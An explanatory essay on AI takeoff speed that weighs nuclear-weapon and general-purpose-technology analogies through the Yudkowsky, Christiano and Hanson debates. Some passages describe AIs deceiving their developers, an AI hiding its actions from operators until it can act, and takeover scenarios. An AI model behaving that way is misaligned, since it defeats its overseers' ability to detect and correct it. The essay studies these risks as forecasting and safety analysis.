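# Is general intelligence a distinct kind of powerful technology? Nuclear weapons, general-purpose machines and the speed of AI takeoff

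## What the claim says and what takeoff speed means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most mental tasks. Forecasters disagree about what sort of invention it would be. The first AGI might resemble the first atomic bomb, which did what no ordinary explosive could as soon as it worked. It might resemble the first good steam engine, which followed decades of poorer engines. People then spent decades more building mines, mills and railways around it. Or the first AGI might resemble neither, because "general intelligence" might be a loose name for many abilities that arrive at different times and from different makers.

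These pictures suggest different expectations about AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability and effect. Someone who has the bomb in mind will tend to expect a short takeoff with little warning, while someone thinking of the steam engine will tend to expect a long one with many weaker machines along the way.

### Four links in the claim

The claim that general intelligence is a distinct and powerful kind of technology has four links:

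1. General intelligence is one thing.
2. A system that has it can do far more than specialised systems, which their makers built or trained for one task or one narrow field.
3. It arrives in one step.
4. That step has rapid effects in the world.

Each link can fail on its own. General intelligence means one system's ability to perform or learn a very wide range of mental tasks, though how wide is disputed. The case for treating it as one thing usually starts with humans. The reference entry *General intelligence* compares them with other animals. Human and chimpanzee DNA is 95% the same, and a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans learn a far greater variety of things. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a human who has seen both can imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside it. The entry argues that something in the human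 brain amounts to one central capacity for learning new fields. However, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by a research group that studies AI forecasting, raises the possibility that humans owe their success to language and what groups can do with it, rather than to vastly better individual brains.

A single capacity could also exist without giving a great advantage. The capability gap is the difference between what a general system can do and what specialised systems can do, alone or combined, and it might be small. According to Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, expects separate systems to do each task better before any one system can do them all. A hospital that already had excellent programs for reading scans, booking patients and drafting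 letters would then gain little from the first general system on the market.

Or the gap between today's machines and AGI could be enormous, with many systems in between. In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a worse AGI would have almost as big an impact as a good one. He therefore expects weaker systems to have transformed the world before AGI arrives. He thinks this argument has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

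The last link fails if AGI arrives suddenly and the world then absorbs it slowly. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI risk now hold something close to this view, expecting AGI within a few years but a very long wait before AI transforms the real world.

Someone can reject one link and still expect fast change. The economist Robin Hanson denies that one project, or a handful, will outstrip all the others, but he has argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double in months, with the growth spread over many projects. Barnett warns readers not to mistake Hanson's view for a prediction that AI will improve slowly.

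### Breaks in a trend, fast progress and short calendar time

A discontinuity is a single advance that puts a measure well above its past trend. AI Impacts expresses the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, it counts a 2007 discontinuity of a bit over five years in a record of chess program strength.

The group leaves out the first appearance of a new thing. When the makers of the Xootr scooter finished their first one, for example, the world's total presumably rose from none to one, which is infinitely many years of progress in one step but is not interesting. A jump would be interesting if it were in something people were already trying to improve, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. There will likewise be a first AGI, but that alone does not settle whether it will be much more useful than the system before it.

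People often confuse a discontinuity with a fast rate of progress, or with progress that takes little calendar time. The forum post *More on disambiguating "discontinuity"* (2020) separates the three. In the invented example below, each row is a score on some test of ability, measured at regular steps.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
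| Broken | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 36 | 38 | 40 |
| Fast without a break | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 |

The broken series gains 2 points a step until step 4, when it gains 20. That is ten steps' worth of earlier progress at once, so if the steps are years, it is a ten-year discontinuity. The series in the bottom row gains 320 points at its last step, far more than the jump in the row above, but it has no discontinuity because it doubles at every step. Anyone who had noticed the doubling by step 3 could have predicted every later number.

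Each step in the table could be any length of time. If a step is a month, the score in the bottom row grows 64-fold in six months. If a step is a decade, the same growth takes sixty years, and even in the broken series, people have ten years to get used to the jump before the next reading.

Whether a series has a break depends partly on how the forecaster extends the earlier trend. A forecaster who saw only the first two numbers in the bottom row, 10 and 20, might draw a straight line, expect 30 next, and be surprised by the 40. Barnett raises the same difficulty about economic history. Technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than between 1700 and 1800, so anyone who extrapolated from the earlier century without foreseeing the Industrial Revolution would have been wrong. AI Impacts says it uses judgement to decide how to extend a trend.

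### How to measure a takeoff

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff speed as the time a machine takes to go from roughly human level to strong superintelligence. Barnett quotes Bostrom's definition of strong superintelligence as intelligence "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would give governments time to react and let people test each somewhat stronger system before moving to the next.

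Behind the bands stands a simple equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve with a given effort. If the effort doubles while recalcitrance halves, intelligence grows four times as fast. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, first because success would attract money and people, and later, after a point he called the crossover, because the AI itself would do most of the work of improving itself. He therefore concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though a slow one was possible. The guide's author was not convinced by the argument. One commenter on the guide objects that developers would already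 have used the easy gains, such as adding hardware or having the system read the whole internet, on the way to human level.

Christiano defines takeoff speed by economic growth. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if no such four-year doubling comes first. In a slow takeoff, output should also double over eight years before it doubles over two, and so on. At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be an economic upheaval, and it could be over in a few years, which is moderate by Bostrom's bands.

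A fast takeoff by this test would have few apparent historical precedents. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* checked estimates of world output for any time when it doubled over some number of years without having earlier doubled within four times as many. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years, and it probably also met the condition between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The data for such remote times are thin. The Industrial Revolution did not meet the condition, so even that was a slow takeoff by Christiano's standard.

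This usage has annoyed many people, because a takeoff that builds up through useful weaker systems can reach its end at an earlier date than one that comes as a sudden jump. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* is a post that makes this complaint in its title.

The test can also classify a takeoff as fast when AI's growth rate has not changed. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and the rest. Suppose the rest stays at 100 while the AI part grows tenfold a year, from 0.05 to 0.5, 5, 50 and 500. Total output then goes from about 100 to 100.5, 105, 150 and 600. World output more than doubles in the last year without having doubled before, so the takeoff counts as fast under Christiano's test.

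Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Christiano's main opponent in this debate, has a different objection to the measure. Christiano had described the fast view as one on which growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky rejected that description. He mainly expects growth to stay at about 5% a year, without ever reaching 3,000%, until an AI kills everybody within seconds. Statistics of world output would then show nothing unusual before the end, just as they would if AI never sped up growth very much, a position that Barnett calls "no takeoff".

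Other measures are meant to track the technology more directly. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, to AI that could automate all of them. Cotra starts from AI that can do all the intellectual work of scientists in batteries, materials, robotics and similar fields, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace those fields would then make in each calendar year. Believers in fast takeoff expect centuries' worth within months or less, while sceptics expect little more than one year's worth per year. Cotra warns that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a less capable system in mind, and that measuring from such a system makes the takeoff look longer.

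### Four views

Yudkowsky holds that general intelligence is a threshold below which a system does little and above which it does far more, much as a nuclear chain reaction either dies out or sustains itself. Hanson and Drexler see intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities, which many developers will build and improve separately. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a general-purpose technology that will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Christiano and Katja Grace of AI Impacts expect weaker systems to do much of what AGI would do before AGI arrives, so that AGI itself is a smaller jump.

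The term "general-purpose technology" comes from economics. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg identify three features of such technologies: many other industries use them as inputs, they have a lot of room for technical improvement, and they make research in the industries that use them more productive. The paper's past examples are the steam engine and the electric motor, with semiconductors and computers as likely successors. These features don't determine how fast a technology advances. A technology could have all three and still begin with a discontinuity, so calling AI a general-purpose technology does not by itself refute Yudkowsky.

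The views partly overlap. Hanson also thinks of AI as an input to the economy, somewhat like electricity, rather than as an invention made at a particular moment.

### What depends on the answer

Takeoff speed affects how much warning people get, but slower progress does not necessarily give more. According to *More on disambiguating "discontinuity"*, a sudden jump could serve as an alarm, though possibly too late for people to act. Progress that is smooth, slow and long might give no alarm, because people would get used to each change. If takeoff takes little calendar time, people will have little chance to react once they notice it. But if progress is smooth, systems just short of AGI will exist, and they could do a great deal of safety research in the time that remains.

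A discontinuity at AGI would also make it more likely that one company or government gets so far ahead that nobody can stop it. Smooth progress lowers that chance but doesn't remove it, because a developer can probably keep a secret for at least a few months, and in a short takeoff that may be enough. Cotra argues that if a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the leading country can probably impose its will on all the others. But if AGI adds half a percentage point to economic growth, a six-month lead is worth very little.

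Another question is whether people can learn from weaker systems how to handle stronger ones. Jan Kulveit, in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), compares a true step with a slope so steep that it looks like a step from far away. A slope always includes intermediate systems, such as AIs that try to deceive their developers but do it badly. A developer who tests for deception throughout training would see those attempts and could slow down or stop. If the change is a true step, no such systems exist, and a safety method that worked below the step may fail above it. Kulveit adds that continuity does not imply safety.

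A commenter on the essay doubted that the distinction would matter in practice if an AI went from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit replied that it would, because developers with fast enough oversight could still halt the training partway. The commenter expected the change to take a year or two, but even that seemed too short, because the safety problems would be hard and competition would rule out a pause.

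## The view that general intelligence is a threshold, as with nuclear weapons

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think that a small improvement in an AI system could produce an enormous change in what it can do. If so, the design of AI systems could change gradually, along the kind of slope Kulveit describes, while their effects still arrived suddenly. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to their case, concerns AI general enough to do anything a human can, from theoretical physics to handling social situations. The leading AI companies say they are trying to build AI of this kind.

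MIRI has no formal definition of this generality. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares admit that they find this unsatisfying in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point instead to people's ability to build skyscrapers and moon rockets. Nobody is born knowing how to build either, and our distant ancestors never worked on them, so our genes can't contain the skill. In *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, also in the supplement, they predict that AI will probably at some point have whatever lets humans, and not chimpanzees, build rockets.

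Yudkowsky has argued that AI has two thresholds, which people often treat as one. One is in generality, where a system gains many skills together, and the other is in self-improvement, where each advance in AI leads to at least one more. In a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said he had never meant self-improvement to explain how AI would reach human-level generality, only how it could go much further afterwards.

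MIRI's warning that superintelligence would kill everyone does not depend on either threshold. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call a very rapid rise "decently likely" but think gradual progress past human ability would end just as badly. A threshold would mainly leave people less time to act.

### The pile in Chicago

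In 1950, Alan Turing compared most minds to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor, that is below its critical size. An idea presented to such a mind produces, on average, less than one idea in return. Turing asked whether a machine could exceed the critical size. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a real pile, the stack of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942.

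When a uranium atom splits, it throws out neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Physicists call the average number of further splittings each splitting causes *k*. A pile that starts with *N* neutrons has about *N* × *k*ⁿ of them after *n* generations. If it starts with a million neutrons, then after 10,000 generations it has about 2,500 if *k* is 0.9994 and about 400 million if *k* is 1.0006.

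Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December, with layer 57 in place, the team began to pull out the last control rod, a strip of wood covered with neutron-absorbing cadmium. After each of the early pulls, the radiation rose and then levelled off. In mid-afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the reading would keep climbing. With *k* at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold, and then Fermi shut the pile down.

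The earlier readings levelled off because uranium always gives off a few neutrons by itself, and when *k* is below 1, each of them starts a chain that dies out. Such a chain contains 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons on average: 10 if *k* is 0.9, 100 if *k* is 0.99 and 1,000 if *k* is 0.999. The readings therefore grew larger as *k* approached 1, which gave Fermi some warning, but he could interpret them only because he knew the theory, and someone who expected 57 layers to behave much like 56 would have been wrong.

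For AI, *k* would be the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. Progress depends on people continuing to work on it if *k* is below 1, but if *k* is above 1, AI systems could keep making better AI systems (recursive self-improvement) much faster than the people who built the first ones could react. Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact because an engineer can add the same kind of brick again and again, but a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same code twice. He therefore did not expect an AI's progress to follow a smooth curve that anyone could calculate in advance.

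AI is also harder to predict than the pile, because an AI that improves itself changes how good it is at making the next improvement. In the pile, the uranium sets *k*, and the neutrons multiply without making more uranium. An AI's *k* could rise as the system gets smarter, or fall as it uses up the easy improvements.

Christiano objects that AI which is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI which is great at it. When they debated in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that it might come only a month before, or an hour. The Chicago pile, too, was almost critical an hour before it became critical. But a pile can also behave as Christiano expects if its multiplication factor, *k*, rises slowly enough. For AI, *k* would be the average number of further improvements that each improvement directly leads to. At a *k* of 0.5, every improvement that people make eventually results in two, counting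 the original, and at 0.9 it results in ten. If AI took several years to go from 0.5 to 1, research would speed up dramatically before the chain reaction could sustain itself. We can't infer from the analogy how long that rise would take.

In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares focus on how narrow the safe range was. The chain reaction in Fermi's pile became self-sustaining at a *k* of 1, and about 0.65% above that the pile could have exploded. Fermi knew about the second limit and stayed well below it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well, so developers could pass such limits without knowing where they are. A commenter on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* had earlier objected that Yudkowsky had no model of AI as precise as Fermi's model of the pile, which predicted what would happen at layer 57.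 Another commenter thought the story showed only that an AI takeoff was plausible.

### Critical mass and explosive power

Nuclear weapons were also thousands of times more powerful than any earlier explosive. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, warned readers not to confuse this jump with the behaviour of a pile. The AI argument is about a single pile that goes from nearly inert to extremely reactive as people add material. Explosive power jumped because weapon makers switched from chemical energy to nuclear energy, which is enormously greater in scale, and there was no natural source in between. Older explosives also worked by chain reactions, so chain reactions don't explain the jump. Grace saw no obvious equivalent in AI of this switch in energy source.

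Grace found that critical mass could explain very little of the jump in explosive power, though it may be why nobody built a weak nuclear bomb first. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear test, and nobody had known before then that concentrating uranium mattered. Even if bombs had grown stronger gradually over those years, each year would still have brought around a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

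Grace argues that the critical-mass argument gives no reason to expect AI to come as a shock just because nuclear weapons did, though someone who remembers that AI is supposed to be like nuclear weapons can easily draw that conclusion. People do mix the critical-mass comparison with the comparison to the bomb's sudden arrival. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), summarises Yudkowsky as holding that the world goes from having no nuclear bomb to having one, without a slightly worse nuclear bomb coming first. On this account, the Hiroshima bomb came from a fundamentally different way of making bombs and was not a bigger version of an old one.

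That argument is about the jump in power, and it applies to AI only if general intelligence differs from the abilities of specialised systems roughly as nuclear energy differs from chemical energy. Facts about chain reactions can't establish this, so Yudkowsky would have to base his reply on something else. His best candidate is human evolution.

### Human ancestors

A human brain is larger than a chimpanzee's but has the same main parts. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans have no extra "engineering" module to explain why they reached the moon and chimpanzees did not. Our ancestors' brains improved gradually, yet humans can do far more than chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that intelligence has at least one threshold.

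In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky guessed at how human intelligence evolved. An ape that gets better at modelling others may get better at modelling itself, which may help it develop language. Language makes possible politics, which favours individuals who can outwit their rivals. Each improvement made the next one easier to find, so evolution need not have worked any faster. He admitted that he did not know the real order of events and had a sample of one.

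*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans about four times as many as chimpanzees. The first step changed little in the world, but the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. Alexander also converts evolutionary time to AI time. Human and chimpanzee ancestors separated about seven million years ago, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution, and the same fraction of the history of AI since the 1950s is about one year. He calls this comparison very forced, but a one-year interval between chimpanzee-level and human-level AI would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

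Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for the things humans are good at. A chimpanzee that was slightly better at science would have gained nothing, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology could go unused for a long time. Alexander compares this to a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the company finally hires salespeople, its sales go from almost zero to millions, and it appears to have made a sudden leap. AI companies are unlikely to leave such easy gains unused, because they constantly try to make their systems useful.

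AI Impacts infers from this objection that if someone had bred animals for human-like success, they could probably have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that did the same things as humans, only somewhat worse. These creatures would have filled the gap in the middle of the series.

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that this was essentially an argument from ignorance. He said human evolution is still evidence about how intelligence works, even if it did not produce human abilities on purpose. Evolution selected human ancestors for making hand axes and outwitting one another, but the resulting brains could also do nuclear physics. So a small change to an ape's brain can open up many new fields at once, and AI researchers might come across a similar change. He agreed that progress should look at least somewhat different when people deliberately try to make a system general.

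Alexander was persuaded that nobody should put too much weight on the chimpanzee example. It shows that a threshold is possible, at least for a process that was optimizing for something other than general usefulness. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI developers will meet one, since they test their systems for general usefulness at every stage.

Size alone is a poor guide to where a threshold would be. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had about 1.5 billion parameters, the model's adjustable numbers. An unofficial estimate puts GPT-4, from 2023, at about 1.8 trillion, which is more than five fourfold increases. If a fourfold increase in brain size separates apes from humans, AI went through several such increases without an equally dramatic change. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know whether one more would be enough or whether AI needs an entirely new design.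 They also note that language and science, which may have been thresholds for our ancestors, need not be thresholds for AIs that had some knowledge of both from the beginning.

### One simple algorithm

General intelligence might depend on a single method that is simple enough for someone to discover in one step. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* has a parable about why such a method would be powerful. Some creatures evolve the ability to add 5 to a number. Later they evolve the ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on, until they have special cases for nearly everything they meet. They never evolve general addition, which would replace all those tricks and work on numbers they had never seen.

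The size of the genome suggests that the brain relies on general methods to some extent. Human DNA has about three billion letters of four kinds, so it holds about 750 megabytes. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, with at least a hundred trillion connections. DNA can't list all those connections, so it must contain compact rules for growing a brain and letting it learn.

The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, also looks fairly similar throughout. In experiments at MIT, Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That part learned to process images. If one kind of tissue can learn to see or to hear, perhaps the brain uses the same learning method for both.

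This evidence supports general learning rules, but not necessarily a single rule. The human genome's 750 megabytes have room for thousands of separate tricks. A brain made of specialised parts could still be general, just as a carpenter can build almost any piece of furniture by combining specialised tools. The biology is also disputed. The essay *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* grew out of its writer's conviction that Yudkowsky had got some neuroscience wrong in a 2011 debate with Hanson.

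AI Impacts doubts that there would be a discontinuity even if general intelligence is simple. People have invented many simple things, and large discontinuities are rare. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, may also already be the simple method. In that case, the main thing missing may have been computing power, which developers can add gradually. The argument from simplicity would be stronger if intelligence were unusually simple even among inventions, and if very simple inventions caused jumps more often than the known record suggests.

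### A missing part

A system that lacks one necessary ability may do very little until it acquires that ability. For example, a job might need five abilities, with the chance of success equal to the product of the chances of getting each part right. An AI that gets each of four parts right 90% of the time, but the fifth only 1% of the time, would do the whole job successfully about 0.7% of the time (0.9⁴ × 0.01). If developers raised the fifth ability to 90%, the AI would succeed 59% of the time, ninety times as often as before.

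In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the part AI is missing could be long-term memory or the ability to keep learning. Alternatively, humans may have crossed the threshold only once many abilities were good enough together. An AI could then be ahead of early humans in most respects and still lack what it needs. Yudkowsky and Soares say there could be a dozen candidates for the missing part, and that whichever company finds the right one might suddenly leave its competitors behind.

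One weakness of the argument is that people can fill in for the missing part. In the example, a person who could do the fifth part correctly 90% of the time would bring the success rate to 59%. Automating that part later would make the work cheaper and faster but would not change the success rate. AI Impacts similarly argues that even if machines must match a person on many skills before they can replace one, new technology can usually work alongside people first, although less efficiently. Christiano adds that if generality is so helpful, designers will accept higher costs or lower speed to get it early. The first general systems would then be weak.

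Yudkowsky found it very plausible that the first general systems will be weak, but he asked what would happen when a company then used a hundred times as much computing power on the same design. He also argued that a system with 95% of the necessary technology often has much less than 95% of the effect. AlphaFold, the AI company DeepMind's protein-structure program, was not accurate enough to replace laboratory methods, but its successor AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough to start doing so.

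He also gave a more worrying example. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to wait, but one that can hide everything has a reason to act, so a small difference in skill could lead to a large difference in behaviour. Human helpers can't make this threshold more gradual, because the AI would be working against them.

### The arguments over AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3

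Two older AI systems became test cases for these arguments. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without human games to study or hand-made rules of strategy. It used one neural network both to choose moves and to judge positions, while its predecessors had used a separate network for each. After three days it was better than any human.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson. In their 2008 debate, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson had written that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of makers and users. AlphaGo Zero used none of the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries, and played better without it. Yudkowsky also pointed to the speed of progress, since about two years earlier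 no program had come close to beating a professional. He had expected gains like that only once AI could improve itself, so he thought events had been more extreme than his own position predicted.

Yudkowsky admitted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI, and that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own practice games. Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He said broad systems had always needed complicated combinations of such tools. He also estimated that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries. That now looks far too long, but it doesn't settle whether AlphaGo Zero was good evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

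Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. He expected Go programs to improve fairly predictably with the money and effort people put in, and DeepMind had put a large team on a problem that had previously attracted much smaller efforts. By the time AGI is close, he argued, companies will already be spending enormous sums, so no one will be able to surprise the rest in this way. AI Impacts had a different doubt about AlphaZero, a later version that learned several games. Even if it was a discontinuity in playing many games with one system, perhaps few people had been trying to do that. One jump among many areas of AI would also be weak evidence about where to expect the next.

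OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) was a better test of generality, because a single model could write essays, translate and answer questions. Yudkowsky said that many abilities had seemed to "click" together between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that Hanson's theory had not allowed for one system to be so general. But he called this generality shallow and thought GPT-3 was below the level at which AI would transform society. He was not convinced that the same design would match a human even with 300 trillion parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3.

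Christiano looked at the same family of models and saw steady improvement as developers made them larger. He predicted a series of bad coding assistants, each a little better than the last, that would greatly speed up programming before anything more dramatic happened. Coding assistants later improved in that way. This was compatible with Yudkowsky's theory, since he also expected weaker systems before the threshold, but for the same reason GPT-3 did little to confirm his theory.

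### AGI as a decisive weapon for one state

Some writers on national security compare AGI to nuclear weapons because of what it could do for the country that gets it first. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology founder Alexandr Wang make this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They warn that a state with a sole lead in superintelligence could gain a decisive military advantage over all others. Rivals would see this coming and have reason to sabotage the project, first with spying and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

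This version of the comparison needs a large capability gap between the leader and everyone else, but it doesn't need AGI to arrive in one step.

The nuclear record gives some reason to doubt that dominance would follow. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear-armed states were no better than other states at forcing concessions. A threat to destroy a city over a minor dispute is hard to believe, and carrying it out would do serious harm to the interests of the state that made it. AGI might be more useful for coercion, because a government could apply it in small amounts, for example by disabling a rival's banks for a day.

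Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that once two countries can each retaliate after being attacked, a better arsenal brings little advantage. A country with AGI would still face rivals with nuclear missiles on submarines. To dominate them, it would need to find the submarines, stop the missiles or prevent the order to launch, and do so reliably enough to risk its own cities on the result.

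One problem with the comparison to mutual assured destruction is that sabotage of an AI project has to come before the project succeeds, whereas a country with a secure nuclear arsenal can wait until an enemy attacks and then respond. Rivals therefore need to know how close the project is. If AGI is a threshold, they might see little sign that the project was near it until it was too late to intervene, so they would have a reason to strike early.

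## The view that intelligence is a collection of many specialised abilities

Arguments for a threshold assume that AI developers are approaching one particular thing, such as a simple algorithm or a missing part. If intelligence is a large collection of separate abilities, there may be no such thing to find. Hanson, Drexler and the AI researcher Yann LeCun hold different versions of this view, none of which rules out a fast takeoff.

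### Hanson's toolkit

Hanson compares intelligence to a set of tools. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he said that people, companies and nations get most of their advantages from many specific tools, and relatively little from the few most general ones. An electrician uses arithmetic every day, for example, but an expert differs from a beginner mostly in knowing particular cables, fittings and faults. Hanson expects minds to work the same way. He thinks the human brain is smart because it contains many powerful parts, none fully general, and uses several for each task.

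Hanson infers that AI progress won't be very lumpy, meaning concentrated in a few large innovations. Suppose a toolkit is worth 1,000 in total, with one tool worth 50 and 950 tools worth 1 each. An inventor who doubles the value of the best tool raises the total by 5%, and one who doubles any other tool raises it by 0.1%. Most innovations will be small because most tools are small. Hanson adds that a big idea usually needs many small matching insights before it works, which spreads its benefits over time. He gives the example of locomotives, whose record speed and efficiency have risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, with the biggest jumps making up a small fraction of the total gain.

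Hanson accepts that AI researchers may have found only small pieces of intelligence so far because they haven't reached the big one, but he wants a reason to believe that intelligence is simple enough to have a big piece. If it has 100,000 parts, hardly any of them can matter a lot, as each would if there were only ten. He suspects that people picture intelligence as whatever made the mathematician John von Neumann brilliant, and that academics, who like elegant theories, then imagine an elegant core. Companies and living things, on which we have better data, compete through many small advantages.

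On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson concedes that nuclear weapons and the origin of humans were exceptions. He attributes the human exception to culture. Our ancestors got somewhat better at watching and copying one another and at controlling their hands and voices, and this let each generation build on what the last one had learned. A human who grew up without any of that knowledge wouldn't be much better than a chimpanzee. Hanson says he would reconsider if scientists found an important difference in design between human brains and those of other primates.

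But his own account includes a threshold. Once a few modest improvements let culture accumulate, humans took over the planet. Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of this and still expect a modest improvement in AI to have an enormous effect.

### Lumpiness in citation counts

Hanson also proposed a way to check whether AI research is unusually lumpy. Other researchers should cite a large advance more often than a small one, so a lumpy field should have a few papers with enormous numbers of citations and many with hardly any. He predicted that citations would be distributed among recent machine learning papers much as they are in other fields.

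His evidence comes from work by physicists. In *Universality of citation distributions* (2008), Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano compared citation counts in 14 fields, including mathematics and one branch of computer science. Raw counts differ greatly between fields. For example, a paper with 100 citations is about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. So they divided each paper's count by the average for its field and year. An aerospace paper with 20 citations scores about 3.5, because the average there is under 6, while a developmental biology paper with 100 citations scores only 2.6. After this adjustment, the distribution of scores was nearly the same in every field.

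Hanson says the common curve is "not that lumpy". In the formula that Radicchi and colleagues fitted to it, the most-cited 1% of papers get about 12% of all citations and the most-cited 10% get about 44%, which some people would call quite lumpy. Hanson's argument therefore depends mainly on the similarity between fields, which later work only partly confirmed.

If every field had the same curve, about 10% of the papers in each should rank among the top 10% overall. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, checked 184 fields and found 55 where the share was below 9% or above 11%. Chance would produce only about 13. Much of the difference came from uncited papers, which Radicchi and colleagues had left out. How papers are grouped also matters. According to *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (2020), physics papers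 from three different journals don't share one curve. Still, none of the fields that Waltman and colleagues checked was far lumpier than the rest. The shares ranged only from 7% in crystallography to 14% in research on paper and wood.

However, citations may be a poor measure of how much an advance matters. The best paper of the year might be slightly better than the second best in one field and a thousand times better in another. If researchers in both fields simply cite the best paper most and the second best a little less, the two citation curves will look the same. Hanson added this objection to his own post. He thought such a case would be a surprising coincidence, but suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant.

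A field can also follow the usual curve in ordinary years and still produce a rare, enormous advance. Radicchi and colleagues found that nuclear physics papers from 1990, 1999 and 2004 followed the same curve as papers on blood diseases, even though nuclear physics had earlier led to the atomic bomb.

Small innovations can still add up to a large jump. A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that many improvements went into the first nuclear bomb, but none added any explosive power on its own because there was not yet a working bomb. Together they raised the explosive power from zero to 22 kilotons.

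### One large innovation in language models

Researchers can also measure innovations in AI directly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied how much new methods have reduced the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level. They trained small models with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated to the scale of models in 2023. Together, the innovations they counted cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 3,360.

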